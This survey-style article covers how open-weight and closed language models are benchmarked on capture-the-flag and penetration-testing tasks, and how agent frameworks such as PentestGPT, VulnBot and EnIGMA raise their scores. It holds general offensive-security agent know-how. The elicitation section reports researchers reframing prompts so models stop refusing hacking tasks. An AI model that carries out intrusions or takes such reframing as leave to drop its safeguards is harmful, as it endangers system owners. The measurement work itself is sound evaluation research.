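# Open-weight models in capture-the-flag and penetration-testing agent frameworks

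## The tests, the models and what a framework does

Since 2023, researchers have measured the hacking skill of language models by giving them security exercises and counting how many they solve. A language model produces only text, so these experiments also need a framework, a program that prompts the model, runs the commands it writes, returns their output and stores the history. Papers also call this a scaffold or harness. Both the model and the framework affect the score, and much of the research on models with freely downloadable weights depends on separating their contributions.

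An open-weight model has parameters, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, that anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Mistral's Mixtral. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, can be used only through an interface its developer controls. Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds in *NYU CTF Bench*. They accessed the closed models with keys from OpenAI and Anthropic that also limit how much text a user may send, and ran the open-weight models on their own server. The difference matters for security because a developer can monitor or cut off someone who misuses a closed model, but cannot do either when someone runs a copy of an open-weight model on a private machine.

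Most of the measurements use capture the flag (CTF), a hacking exercise in which the player must find a hidden string, the flag. The flag may be in an encrypted file, for example, or behind the login of a deliberately vulnerable website. A penetration test, which has no flag, is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. The tester must discover which machines exist, get into one and work onward from there, then give the owner a list of things to fix. PentestGPT is an early framework that uses a language model to plan this kind of work. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising or measuring attacks that take many steps. It is closer to a real intrusion than a CTF task is, but can still be scored automatically.

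### One task, turn by turn

*InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) describes a run in which GPT-4 solves a beginners' forensics task. (A caption in the paper labels the task binary exploitation, but it involves no exploitation.) The flag is somewhere in a disk image, a single file that reproduces the contents of a computer's disk. The framework sends the model the task text and a hint that a particular forensics toolkit may be useful.

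GPT-4 replies with a command that installs the toolkit. The framework runs the command in a container, a sealed-off Linux system that it can reset afterwards, and sends back the output. This exchange is one turn. The model next prints the disk's partition table and infers from it that a significant part of the disk is unallocated and that a Linux partition begins at a certain sector. It lists the files there, but none has a promising name. It then searches all the subfolders in case the file is in one of them, but the output is too long to be useful. It repeats the search with a filter on the file name, gets a single result, prints that file, identifies the flag in it and submits the flag. The framework compares the submitted string with the stored one and records a 1 because they match. Any other string would have scored 0.

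Without the hint about the toolkit in its prompt, GPT-4 took a wrong approach and failed the same task. Even its small success with the hint therefore depended partly on the prompt.

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, write the loop as three operations, which repeat until the model submits an answer or runs out of turns:

- Act: from its memory, the model produces a response, which contains an action.
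- Execute: the framework carries out the action, which changes the state of the environment and yields an output.
- Update: the framework adds the response and the output to the memory for the next turn.

"Memory" here means the text that the framework sends to the model each turn. The model retains nothing else between turns, and the framework may not send everything. In the agent that Zhang and colleagues built, the memory holds the opening prompt and the last three responses with their outputs, so by the tenth turn the output of the sixth is gone. To compensate, the model is prompted to include a running log and a plan in every response. The agent is also limited to 15 turns. The same model would work under quite different conditions in a framework that kept the whole history and allowed 40 turns.

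The format a model must use for its commands is another such setting. Shao and colleagues gave their models a few tools, including a command runner, a decompiler (which turns a compiled program back into something like source code), a flag checker and a way to give up. OpenAI's models could call these tools natively, but for Llama 3 and Mixtral the framework had to describe the tools in a text format and translate the models' replies into calls. If that translation works badly, the score makes the model look weaker than it is.

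### The three benchmarks

Three public collections of CTF tasks recur in almost all of this work. They differ in difficulty, and each has its own measure of task difficulty.

Yang and colleagues assembled InterCode-CTF from 100 tasks on picoCTF, a practice site that Carnegie Mellon University runs for high-school students. Each task has an instruction, some files and a hidden flag. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) counts 33 tasks in general skills, 27 in reverse engineering (working out what a finished program does), 19 in cryptography, 15 in forensics, 4 in binary exploitation (using a bug in a program to attack it) and 2 in web security. The tasks are short. According to Zhang and colleagues, the people who assembled the set needed 3.5 minutes for an average task.

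NYU CTF Bench takes its tasks from CSAW, New York University's yearly competition. Shao and colleagues started with 568 past tasks and kept 200, from 2017 to 2023, after checking by hand that each could still be set up and solved. CSAW's organisers gave each task a value of up to 500 points before anyone attempted it, so the difficulty ratings are expert guesses.

Cybench has only 40 tasks, from four professional competitions held between 2022 and 2024. Zhang and colleagues rate the difficulty of each task by its first-solve time, the time the fastest human team needed in the original contest. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. They judge one of the tasks rated hardest in NYU CTF Bench to be about as hard as a Cybench task that took the first team 45 minutes.

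| | InterCode-CTF | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | picoCTF | CSAW, 2017–2023 | HackTheBox, SekaiCTF, Glacier, HKCert |
| Level | high school | university | professional |
| Tasks published | 100 | 200 | 40 |
| Tasks that Zhuo and colleagues could run | 91 | 192 | 40 |
| Largest categories | general skills 33, reverse engineering 27 | cryptography 52, reverse engineering 51 | cryptography 16, web 8 |
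| Difficulty rating | none per task; 3.5 minutes on average | points from the organisers | first-solve time |

The fourth row comes from *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an Amazon project that trains open-weight models for these tests. CTF tasks break over time as websites vanish and software packages change. Zhuo and colleagues found faults in about 6 percent of the tasks, and 17 were beyond repair. Turtayev and colleagues used 85 of the InterCode-CTF tasks. They dropped twelve that needed internet resources no longer available, two that needed a model that can see images, and one whose website had changed. Inspect Evals' *InterCode*, a ready-made version of the test, uses 78. Percentages reported on "InterCode-CTF" may therefore be based on different sets of tasks.

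### What a flag measures

Flags are useful in tests because nobody has to judge the answer. A program can check thousands of attempts by comparing strings, and two laboratories that check the same answer will agree. A model is also unlikely to guess the right string.

The rules for a pass vary between benchmarks. Cybench counts a run as passed if the flag appears in the output of a command, even if the model never submits it. In InterCode-CTF the model must submit the flag, and Turtayev and colleagues saw agents find it but run out of their ten turns before submitting it. Those runs would have passed under Cybench's rule. Inspect Evals by default allows three wrong submissions on a task, whereas a Cybench run ends with the first answer.

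Counting captured flags also doesn't show how far a failed attempt got. Cybench therefore splits its tasks into subtasks, such as identifying the file that contains the fault, and can give partial credit. The two scoring methods rank models differently. OpenAI's o1-preview answered the highest share of subtasks correctly, 46.8 percent. Without subtasks to guide them, however, o1-preview captured 10 percent of the flags and Claude 3.5 Sonnet captured 17.5 percent. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) presents DeepRed, a newer CTF benchmark that also gives partial credit.

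A more serious problem is that a model may submit a correct flag it remembers from training, since the tasks and their solutions are public. Turtayev and colleagues noticed an agent submitting flags that belonged to other tasks, so they told an agent to submit flags without solving anything. It got nine right. They attributed seven of these to easy tasks, since one or two turns had been enough, and conceded that the experiment was inconclusive. Results from the CSAW competition are inconsistent. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, Claude 3 beat the median human score in the 2022 final but scored nothing in 2023, after its training data ended, which suggests it had memorized the earlier tasks. GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern, scoring points in the 2023 qualifying round and none in 2022. Each result rests on a handful of solved tasks, so neither is strong evidence.

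Zhang and colleagues point out that a CTF task usually tests one skill, whereas a real intrusion may chain several weaknesses. Also, no one defends the system while the model works.

### The measures

Write S(M, F) for the score of model M in framework F: the percentage of tasks it solves. Five measures build on it.

**Pass@k** is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k independent attempts.

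Pass@k = tasks solved at least once in k attempts ÷ all tasks

If a model tries each of ten tasks five times, solving three on the first attempt and six at least once, its Pass@1 is 30 percent and its Pass@5 is 60 percent. The rise can be steep, because a model that solves a task with probability p on each try solves it at least once in k tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 20 percent, five tries give 67 percent. Attempts count as independent only if the framework resets both the container and the model's history between them. Papers use different values of k. Shao and colleagues made five attempts per task, and Zhuo and colleagues report Pass@1 as their main figure. *Cybench* uses one attempt to compare eight models and the best of three to compare frameworks.

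**The pooled score** combines several benchmarks by adding up tasks.

Pooled score = tasks solved on all benchmarks ÷ tasks on all benchmarks

A model that solves 60 of 100 easy tasks and 5 of 50 hard ones has a pooled score of 65 out of 150, or 43 percent, while the plain average of its two percentages, 60 and 10, is 35. The column that Zhuo and colleagues label "Average" contains pooled scores. The open-weight Qwen3-32B solved 71 of 323 tasks, so its pooled score is 22.0 percent, while the mean of its three percentages would be 25.2. NYU CTF Bench gets 59 percent of the weight in the pooled score because it is the largest set.

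**The framework contribution** is the change in score when the framework changes and the model stays the same.

Framework contribution = S(M, new framework) − S(M, old framework)

If a model solves 30 percent of the tasks in one framework and 45 percent of the same tasks in another, the change of framework adds 15 percentage points.

**The gap in points** compares the best model of each kind on the same tasks in the same framework.

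Gap = S(best closed model, F) − S(best open-weight model, F)

The best closed model scores 60 percent and the best open-weight model scores 48, a gap of 12 points. This gap shrinks as a test becomes too easy, however the models change, because no model can score above 100.

**The lag in months** turns the comparison into time.

Lag = release date of the first open-weight model that matches the score − release date of the closed model

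Suppose a closed model appears in March 2024 and scores 40 percent. An open-weight model reaches 35 percent in June, and another reaches 42 percent in January 2025. The lag is ten months, from March to January. If no open-weight model has reached 40 percent yet, the lag is at least the time since March 2024.

All five depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, attempts or training used to bring out what a model can do. For example, when models refused on ethical grounds, Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt to tell them that they were cybersecurity experts assessing a system. After that, only two Claude models still refused. Without this change, the refusals would have counted as failures.

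### Why a score belongs to a pair

Take an open-weight and a closed model, and two frameworks, X and Y, with these invented scores:

| | Framework X | Framework Y |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | 20 | 40 |
| Closed model | 30 | 45 |

One paper tests the open-weight model in framework X and reports a score of 20. Another tests the closed model in framework Y and reports 45. The scores differ by 25 points, but the gap between the models is 10 points in X and 5 in Y. The rest of the difference comes from the framework. Switching from X to Y adds 20 points to the open-weight model's score but 15 to the closed model's, so there is no single way to divide the 25 points. The framework accounts for 20 and the model gap for 5 if the framework's effect is measured on the open-weight model, or 15 and 10 if it is measured on the closed model.

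Published comparisons mix these effects. Turtayev and colleagues list four results on InterCode-CTF: 40 of 100 tasks for the original agent with GPT-4, 72 of 100 for EnIGMA (a framework with interactive security tools), 24 of 81 for a Google DeepMind team with Gemini 1.0, and 81 of 85 for their own agent, which used GPT-4o to act and o1-preview to plan, with up to five attempts per task. The model, the framework, the number of attempts and the set of tasks can all differ between these results. If EnIGMA also failed the fifteen tasks that Turtayev and colleagues dropped as unsolvable, counting only the remaining tasks raises its score from 72 to 85 percent and narrows its gap to their agent's 95 percent from 23 points to 10.

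In *Cybench*, the ranking of models changes with the agent even when the tasks and the number of attempts stay the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each solved 17.5 percent of the 40 tasks with the standard agent. When Zhang and colleagues let the models control a live terminal instead, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to 20 percent and GPT-4o fell to 10. That ten-point gap is only four tasks, too few for a firm conclusion about either model, but results from the standard agent alone would have suggested that the two were equal.

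## Frameworks that plan a penetration test: PentestGPT and its successors

A penetration test is harder for a framework than a CTF task because it lasts longer. One scan of a machine can return thousands of words, most of them useless, and an early detail may matter only near the end. PentestGPT grew out of a study of how models lose track of such details.

### How models fail in a long test

In *PENTESTGPT*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) first tested models without a framework. They took 13 vulnerable practice machines from the training platforms HackTheBox and VulnHub and used published solutions to divide the attacks on them into 182 sub-tasks, such as scanning a machine for open network ports or cracking a password. Three certified testers then attempted the machines independently, and the researchers adjusted the list where a machine had more than one valid solution.

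The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard, all closed. A human expert described the target to the model in a chat window, carried out whatever it proposed and typed back the result. GPT-4 completed 95 of the 182 sub-tasks (52 percent), Bard 50 and GPT-3.5 42. GPT-4 also completed the whole break-in on five machines, four easy and one of medium difficulty. No model did so on either of the two hard machines.

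The most common cause of failure was lost context, meaning that the model no longer used something it had found out earlier. Deng and colleagues counted 74 such cases, compared with 55 faulty commands and 45 deadlocks. Part of the problem is that a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. GPT-4's limit at the time was 8,000 or 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), depending on the version, and a single tool that searches a website for hidden folders can produce thousands of tokens of output.

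A larger context window would not have fixed everything, because the models focused on the latest exchange even when the earlier ones still fit. They worked on one service until they ran out of ideas and neglected the others. On the VulnHub machine Hackable II, for example, a tester has to notice that the file service and the website share the same files. GPT-4 found the weakness in the file service but never connected it to the website.

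### One finding, three modules

PentestGPT divides the work among three modules, each a separate conversation with the language model with its own instructions. The parsing module shortens raw material such as scan results, web pages and source code. The reasoning module keeps the overall plan and picks the next sub-task. The generation module turns that sub-task into commands.

The plan is a task tree, which Deng and colleagues define as a pair (N, A). N is a set of nodes with a single root, in which every other node has exactly one parent. A assigns each node a set of attributes, each with a name and a value. In practice the tree is a nested list in plain text. For example, the item "test the web service" might have the status "ongoing", with smaller items beneath it marked "to-do" or "completed".

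In a test of Carrier, a HackTheBox machine of medium difficulty, a scan shows that the machine runs a web server. The human operator pastes the scan output into PentestGPT and labels it as tool output. The parsing module condenses the output, and the reasoning module writes the result into the tree.

The framework then checks that the model has changed only the leaves, the items with nothing beneath them. A scan result should not alter the rest of the plan, so a change higher up suggests that the model has made something up, and the model must redo the update. On Carrier, the updated tree has two open items, scanning the web server and checking the remote-login service for known weaknesses, and the model rates the first as more promising.

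The chosen sub-task goes to the generation module, which starts a new conversation for each sub-task to keep the rest of the test out of its context. The module expands the sub-task into steps and writes the command for a common web scanner. The operator runs the command and pastes in the output, and the cycle starts again.

The tree still lists the remote-login service as an open item, so the service is in the reasoning module's input every time the module selects the next step. In an ordinary chat, the mention of the service would by now be far back in the conversation.

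### What the human operator did

PentestGPT does not run commands itself. Deng and colleagues told their testers to follow the model's instructions exactly, even when they spotted an obvious error, and to report the results without comment. But for tools with a graphical interface, the testers relied on their own expertise to operate the tool, then described what they had done and seen. When a model gave instructions for the wrong version of a tool, they judged whether the instructions would have worked on an older version and adjusted them. Users can also ask the reasoning module questions and edit the tree by hand.

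It is hard to say how much of a PentestGPT result is due to the model, because the person using it can do some of the work. Isozaki, Shrestha and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Automated Penetration Testing*, watched a video of PentestGPT's lead developer using it to break into a HackTheBox machine. The developer worked out for himself that a firewall was making a tool fail, picked out the useful part of the output, and read and ran an exploit without asking the model.

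*AutoPenBench* (2024) tests agents on 33 penetration-testing tasks that range from introductory exercises to real vulnerable systems. A fully autonomous agent solved 21 percent of the tasks, including 27 percent of the simple ones and only one real-world task. A version that a human could assist solved 64 percent. The agent is not PentestGPT, and its human helpers may have done more than Deng and colleagues allowed, but the 43-point gain is still more than most frameworks in this section add.

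### What PentestGPT added to GPT-4

PentestGPT solved eight of the 13 machines with GPT-4, three more than GPT-4 alone. It solved two with GPT-3.5, one more than GPT-3.5 alone. Neither version solved a hard machine. Deng and colleagues say this is because the framework does not add to a model's knowledge of vulnerabilities.

The paper's headline figures are larger, with PentestGPT completing 228.6 percent more sub-tasks than GPT-3.5 and 58.6 percent more than GPT-4. Both figures fit a total of 138 completed sub-tasks (42 × 3.286 and 87 × 1.586). If that is right, the first figure compares PentestGPT running GPT-4 with bare GPT-3.5, so it includes the gain from a better model. The second keeps the model the same but implies that bare GPT-4 completed 87 sub-tasks, whereas the earlier experiment reported 95, which would make the increase 45 percent. The framework would then add 24 percentage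 points of the 182 sub-tasks if the baseline is 95, or 28 if it is 87.

Deng and colleagues also switched off one module at a time. Without parsing, the score fell only slightly. Without generation, PentestGPT still had the tree but did only slightly better than bare GPT-4. Without reasoning, it completed about 74 sub-tasks, 53.6 percent as many as the full version and fewer than GPT-4 completed with no framework. The researchers attribute this to the generation module's long instructions, which crowd the conversation when there is no tree to organize it. Most of the gain therefore came from combining the tree with detailed instructions.

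The 13 machines had public solutions that the models might have seen in training. Deng and colleagues checked for this by asking the models whether they knew each machine, but the check is weak because a model can reproduce a solution without recognising the machine's name. Their live trial is better evidence. They ran PentestGPT with GPT-4 on five easy and five medium machines then active on HackTheBox, with five attempts at each.

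The PentestGPT paper gives three different counts of the machines solved in this 10-machine trial. The introduction has four, the results table marks five, and the table's total row has six. The counts of successful attempts support five, of which four were easy and one was medium. Pass@5, the share of machines solved at least once in five attempts, was therefore 50 percent, while 17 of the 50 individual attempts (34 percent) succeeded. Model usage cost 131.5 dollars. The paper's average of 21.9 dollars per target divides that by six, but dividing by the five machines solved gives 26.3 dollars.

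PentestGPT also entered picoMini, a beginners' CTF competition, and placed 24th of 248 teams. It solved 9 of the 13 tasks worth 250 points or less and none of the 8 worth more.

### An open-weight model in the same framework

Deng and colleagues tested PentestGPT only with OpenAI's models. Isozaki and colleagues ran it with both OpenAI's GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, a very large open-weight model from Meta. They used 13 VulnHub machines, which they divided into 152 tasks.

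They also set stricter rules for human help. For most steps, the tester could only copy and paste. The model had five tries at each step, or ten at the initial survey of the machine. If it still failed, the tester gave it the correct command and its result and went on to the next task, so every task got a score. They report that Deng and colleagues stopped at the first failure on each machine, so percentages from the two benchmarks aren't comparable.

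Summed across categories, Llama completed 65 of the 152 tasks (43 percent) and GPT-4o 52 (34 percent), so the open-weight model was nine points ahead in this test. It did better on seven machines, tied on four and did worse on two. The largest difference was in exploitation, the step of using a weakness to get in, where Llama completed 17 of 44 tasks and GPT-4o 11. Neither model took over any machine without failing at least one step.

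Isozaki and colleagues think GPT-4o's performance suffered because it stuck to one approach, sometimes repeating it after the tester reported that it had failed. Llama retained less information (it never kept the target's address), and they suspect this made it more likely to switch approaches.

Both models attempted the same tasks in the same framework, which makes this a fairer comparison than most, but their prompts differed slightly. With PentestGPT's standard prompts, Llama answered so briefly that it lost track of its tasks, so the researchers told it to be "helpful and comprehensive". GPT-4o used the standard prompts. This difference may favor Llama less than it seems to, because PentestGPT's developers wrote the standard prompts while working with OpenAI's models.

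Human judgement is a bigger worry. When a model listed several commands for surveying a machine, the rules let the tester choose one that would work. Isozaki and colleagues also suspect that Llama benefited from having human evaluators, who had to ask it for specifics because its advice was vaguer. Each model had only one trial, and Llama's lead of 13 tasks is about one and a half standard errors even if all 152 tasks are treated as independent, though tasks on the same machine are not. The result is good evidence that Llama 3.1 405B was close to GPT-4o in this framework, but weak evidence that it was better.

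Their other experiment changed the framework and kept Llama. In PentestGPT as they found it, each module saw only the last five exchanges, and anything older survived only if it had reached the tree. On one machine GPT-4o no longer took the remote-login service into account by the time it had the password for it, which is exactly the kind of failure the tree should prevent. Isozaki and colleagues made three changes, each on top of the last, and tested them on two machines with 21 tasks:

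| Version of PentestGPT, with Llama 3.1 405B | Tasks completed, of 21 |
|---|---|
| Original | 9 |
| + a running summary of all earlier summaries | 11 |
| + a structured to-do list in place of the plain-text tree | 12 |
| + passages retrieved from an online hacking handbook | 14 |

The total gain is 24 points, about as much as PentestGPT had added to GPT-4. This result comes from five tasks and one run, and the model could read only 8,000 tokens at a time, compared with 128,000 in the main comparison. The shorter limit probably makes memory aids look more useful than they otherwise would.

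The to-do list also had a drawback. On one machine, Llama filled it with entries of a single kind and ignored the tester's corrections, and its score on surveying that machine fell. Isozaki and colleagues concluded that a good agent may need summaries and retrieval, but they were unsure about the structured list.

### VulnBot and xOffense

Both PentestGPT experiments needed a human operator, but VulnBot, a framework from 2025, runs without one. It divides a penetration test into reconnaissance, scanning and exploitation and gives each phase to a separate agent, an instance of the model with its own role. A task graph records which tasks must come before others, so the agents work in a sensible order.

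*xOffense* (Phung, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports that VulnBot completed 69.05 percent of the AutoPenBench sub-tasks and solved 30.3 percent of the tasks. That is 10 of 33 tasks, three more than the autonomous agent in *AutoPenBench* solved. The margin is small and the two results come from different experiments, so it is hard to credit the difference to VulnBot's design.

An agent can complete a high share of sub-tasks and still fail most of the tests, because it must complete every step to solve a task. If each step independently succeeded 69 percent of the time, an agent would finish a three-step task only 33 percent of the time.

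Phung and colleagues built xOffense by modifying VulnBot. They kept its three phases but replaced the large general-purpose models that such systems use, including GPT-4o and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3, with Qwen3-32B, a much smaller open-weight model. They first trained it further (fine-tuned it) on worked examples of penetration testing, whereas other projects fine-tune on recorded runs of CTF tasks. They chose a model of this size because an organisation can run it on its own machines, without paying API fees or sending data about its security weaknesses to another company.

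Phung and colleagues report a sub-task completion rate of 79.17 percent, ten points above VulnBot's. But xOffense's agents also get what they call grey-box prompts, which contain partial information about the target, such as observed services or summaries of earlier scans. The ten points could therefore come from the model, the training or the hints. Separating these effects would require giving VulnBot's original models the same hints and running Qwen3-32B in xOffense without the extra training. Still, the result shows that, with this support, a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model can complete most of the steps in these tests.

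### Comparing frameworks with a plain agent

New frameworks usually outperform older ones in their developers' own tests. *APT-Agent* (2026) describes a fully automated framework that corrects invented commands and keeps a record of those it has already used. Its developers tested it on seven services on Metasploitable 2, a deliberately vulnerable practice system. APT-Agent succeeded in 84.29 percent of attempts, compared with 48.57 percent for a system named Script Kiddie and 18.57 percent for PentestGPT. The developers call the conditions matched, but the task suits their framework better. PentestGPT's task tree has little to keep track of across seven separate services, and Deng and colleagues designed PentestGPT for a human operator who could notice when a command was wrong.

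Such tables can also mix the effects of framework and model. To separate them, *Baselines Before Architecture* uses a plain baseline agent that runs the same model as the framework. The paper tests three general coding assistants, Codex, OpenCode and Pi, in close to their default form and without any special design for security work.

The developers of PentestGPT have since supplied the data for such a check. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, ran older frameworks and a new one, PentestGPT v2, with the same models on the same tasks. They used XBOW, a set of 104 web-security tasks, the 13 machines of the PentestGPT benchmark, and GOAD, a simulated company network of five computers. To find out which parts of the new framework mattered, they began with a bare version, in which the model had only a command line and simple prompts,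 and added the parts one by one. All the results below use GPT-5.2 in its extended reasoning mode:

| Framework | XBOW tasks solved (%) | Machines taken over, of 13 | GOAD computers, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare command line | 54 | 8 | 2 |
| AutoPT | 50 | 7 | 1 |
| PentestGPT (original) | 53 | 8 | 1 |
| VulnBot | 56 | 9 | 2 |
| PentestAgent | 61 | 9 | 2 |
| PentestGPT v2, tools only | 68 | 9 | 2 |
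| + difficulty-guided search | 77 | 11 | 3 |
| + memory (complete) | 85 | 12 | 4 |

The original PentestGPT did no better than the bare command line. Its task tree raised GPT-4's score by about 24 points in 2023, on a different measure, but gave GPT-5.2 no measurable gain. VulnBot's three phases added two points on XBOW and one machine, which is within the variation between runs. Only PentestAgent, which looks up security documentation while it works, clearly outperformed the plain agent, and only on XBOW.

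Deng and colleagues attribute this to the older frameworks compensating for weaknesses that newer models no longer have. PentestGPT summarised because models could take in little text, and multi-agent designs split up the work because models followed long instructions badly. As evidence, they cite a shrinking difference between frameworks. On XBOW, the five frameworks they tested scored from 27 to 39 percent with GPT-4o and from 40 to 49 percent with GPT-5, so the gap between the highest and lowest scores fell from 44 to 22.5 percent of the lowest score.

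This is weaker support than it sounds. The range narrowed only from 12 points to 9. On the 13 machines, the reported narrowing from two machines to one leaves out Cochise, which is specialized for company networks and stayed at four machines while the others rose to seven or eight. The comparison with a bare command line is the stronger argument.

If their explanation is right, these older designs should still help models with the older weaknesses, and smaller open-weight models may be among them. The 2026 experiments can't settle this because they tested only closed models.

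### The failures that better tools fix

To see why the older frameworks failed, Deng and colleagues examined 200 records of failed attempts, 40 from each of five frameworks. Two researchers classified them separately, then resolved their disagreements.

In 42 percent of the failures, the agent had the right idea but could not carry it out because it lacked a tool, got the syntax wrong or misread the output. Better engineering helps with these failures. When the researchers gave PentestGPT the documentation it lacked, its XBOW score with GPT-4o rose from 27 to 38 percent. PentestGPT v2 puts 38 security tools behind fixed interfaces, which check a command before it runs and return the output in a standard form. These interfaces raised the bare agent's XBOW score from 54 to 68 percent.

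The other 58 percent were failures of planning, in which the agent had the tools and knowledge it needed:

| Planning failure | Share of all failures (%) |
|---|---|
| Lost something it had found earlier | 18 |
| Committed to one route too early | 16 |
| Kept gathering information and never acted on it | 12 |
| Completed the steps but failed to join them into a chain | 12 |

The first two rows are the problems that Deng and colleagues set out to solve in 2023. The most common kind of failure depends on the length of the task. XBOW tasks usually take one to three steps, and better tools would have fixed 68 percent of the failures there. On GOAD, where an attack takes five to ten steps, 79 percent of the failures would have persisted even with better tools. The new tools did not increase the number of computers the bare agent compromised on GOAD.

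### Estimating when to give up

Deng and colleagues trace the planning failures to a common cause: the agents cannot tell how hard a route is while they are on it. A human tester who has failed five times in one place usually tries another. PentestGPT v2 gives each branch of its search a difficulty score D, between 0 and 1:

D = 0.3·H + 0.3·(1 − E) + 0.2·C + 0.2·(1 − S)

H is the model's estimate of how many steps remain, scaled against the other open branches. E is the strength of the evidence, from 0.3 for a guess to 1.0 for a working login. C is the share of the model's text limit already in use, and S is the success rate on the branch so far.

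Suppose the agent is following a guess (E = 0.3) that looks long (H = 0.8), has used half its text limit (C = 0.5) and has failed three times, which gives a smoothed success rate of 0.2. Then D = 0.24 + 0.21 + 0.10 + 0.16 = 0.71. The agent gathers more information when D is above 0.6 and attacks when it is below 0.3. In between, the model decides. If the branch later looks the longest of all (H = 1) and the agent has used 70 percent of its text limit, D rises to 0.81. The framework drops a branch when D is above 0.8 after at least three attempts, though it may return if it later finds a password that makes the branch look more promising.

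The model's estimates only need to be roughly right, because the formula uses just their relative values. In a pilot, GPT-4o's estimates of the remaining steps were off by 4.2 steps on average, but they ranked the branches in approximately the right order (a rank correlation of 0.71).

A database outside the conversation records the computers, services and passwords that the agent has found. It serves the same purpose as the old task tree, but a program maintains it, so the model cannot corrupt it by rewriting the text.

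The two additions raised the XBOW score from 68 to 85 percent and the number of machines from nine to 12. As intended, v2 also switched routes sooner, after an average of 5.1 steps on the 13 machines, compared with 12.4 for the original PentestGPT.

Deng and colleagues also report that difficulty estimates cut the rate of planning failures from 58 to 27 percent while the rate of tool failures stayed the same. The 58 percent was a share of all failures. If the 27 percent were too, the share of tool failures would have risen, since shares must add up to 100. The 27 percent is probably relative to the original number of failed runs, but they do not explain it.

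Live results improved as well. In a HackTheBox season from May to August 2025, v2 with Claude Opus 4.1 solved 10 of 13 newly released machines, including all eight rated easy or medium, and placed in the top 100 of 8,036 participants. In the 2023 trial, the original with GPT-4 solved five of ten easy and medium machines. The model, the framework and the machines all changed between the two trials, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

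The one benchmark machine that v2 could not take over uses a custom communication protocol with no public documentation. The agent failed three times and then dropped the branch, as its formula required. Long routes and routes that need an original idea get the same high score, so the agent abandons both. Deng and colleagues regard this as a limit of current models that better search will not remove.

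## Frameworks that give the model a command line: InterCode-CTF, EnIGMA and EnIGMA+

GPT-5.2 did about as well with a bare command line as in most of the older planning frameworks. Even a bare command line still requires choosing how many commands the model may issue, how much of each output it receives and how much of the earlier exchange it keeps. CTF tasks need less planning than penetration tests, and CTF frameworks consist mostly of such settings and extra command-line tools.

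### The limits of the original InterCode-CTF agent

Turtayev and colleagues, at Palisade Research, used the original InterCode-CTF agent as their baseline and listed its limits. The model has ten turns per task, and on each turn it sees the task text and the last five commands with their outputs. The framework cuts every output to 500 characters, about six full lines in a terminal.

If the answer depends on a script of 3,000 characters, roughly a page, the model needs at least six turns to read it, which leaves four to work out the answer and submit it. The model also never has the whole script in view. It is shown only the last five outputs, each up to 500 characters, so the first piece has dropped out by the time the sixth arrives. The model can avoid this by searching the file for a particular word, but only if it can identify a useful search term.

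Submitting the flag also takes a turn, so the model must find the flag by turn nine. If a task hides the flag in several pieces, the model can no longer see a piece from turn three when it reaches turn nine. It also can't see on turn eight that a command failed on turn two, so it may well try the command again.

Keeping more history does not necessarily solve this. On InterCode's database and command-line tasks, Yang and colleagues found that success levelled off in later turns and that models often repeated earlier actions. They suspect that models get worse at picking out what matters as the history grows.

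Turtayev and colleagues nevertheless kept the full history in their own agent. They raised the limit on each output to 3,500 characters, and kept a limit only because about a tenth of the outputs would not have fit into the model's context window. They also raised the turn limit to 12, to give agents time to submit a flag, and later to 30.

### How EnIGMA handles long files

EnIGMA, a framework from 2024, lets the model page through long material. It took its file tools from SWE-agent, a framework for repairing software. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, argue that a language model needs an interface built around its own weaknesses, much as programmers work better in a code editor than at a plain terminal. (John Yang, the first author, also led InterCode.)

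The prompts that Zhuo and colleagues reproduce in *Cyber-Zero* describe the model's commands for viewing, searching and editing files. Opening a file displays 100 numbered lines. Other commands scroll up or down, jump to a given line, or search a file or folder. To change a file, the model names a range of lines and supplies the replacement text. If the edit would introduce a syntax error into a Python file, the framework rejects it and shows the error.

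The 100-line window comes from experiments with SWE-agent, in which GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0 percent of 300 software-repair tasks with this window and 12.7 percent when shown whole files. SWE-agent also shortens the history, but differently from InterCode-CTF's agent. It keeps the model's reasoning and commands and reduces each output before the last five to a single line, so the model can still see what it has tried. When the framework kept every old output in full, the score fell to 15.0 percent. That nine-task drop could be chance, but both results suggest that showing a model more text can hurt its performance.

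EnIGMA has commands that decompile a compiled program or list its machine instructions. By default, each prints only the main function. If the output is still too long, EnIGMA can have a language model summarise it, as PentestGPT's parsing module does.

Some of the rules also affect what a score means. A wrong flag uses up a turn but does not end the run, whereas in Cybench it would. The instructions tell the model that its container has internet access and that it may use any online resource. Zhuo and colleagues collected thousands of published CTF solutions from a public website to build their training data, so a model with internet access could in principle look up a solution.

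### Why a plain command loop cannot hold a debugger open

A debugger runs another program step by step and lets the user pause it and inspect its memory. Security testers use debuggers to find out what a program does when they don't have its source code.

In an ordinary command loop, the model's next turn begins only after the current command finishes. A debugger prints a prompt and waits for an instruction, which the model cannot give until its next turn. The debugger therefore keeps waiting until a time limit expires and the framework stops it, which also ends the paused program.

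The model can get around this by writing all its debugger commands in advance and running them as a batch. But where to pause next often depends on what the first pause reveals, so the model has to restart the program with a longer list each time, and some values in memory may change between runs. Server connections have the same problem. If the server sets a new puzzle for each connection, the model can't reconnect and use its answer to the previous one, so it has to write a program that solves the puzzle while the connection is open.

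EnIGMA keeps the debugger running between turns. One command starts a session and returns immediately. Others, each used in an ordinary turn, set a breakpoint, continue the program, advance it by a few instructions or send the debugger any other command. Similar commands open a connection to a server, send a line of text and close the connection. After every output, the framework prints the name of the open file, the current folder and the active session, because the model could otherwise lose track of whether a session was still running.

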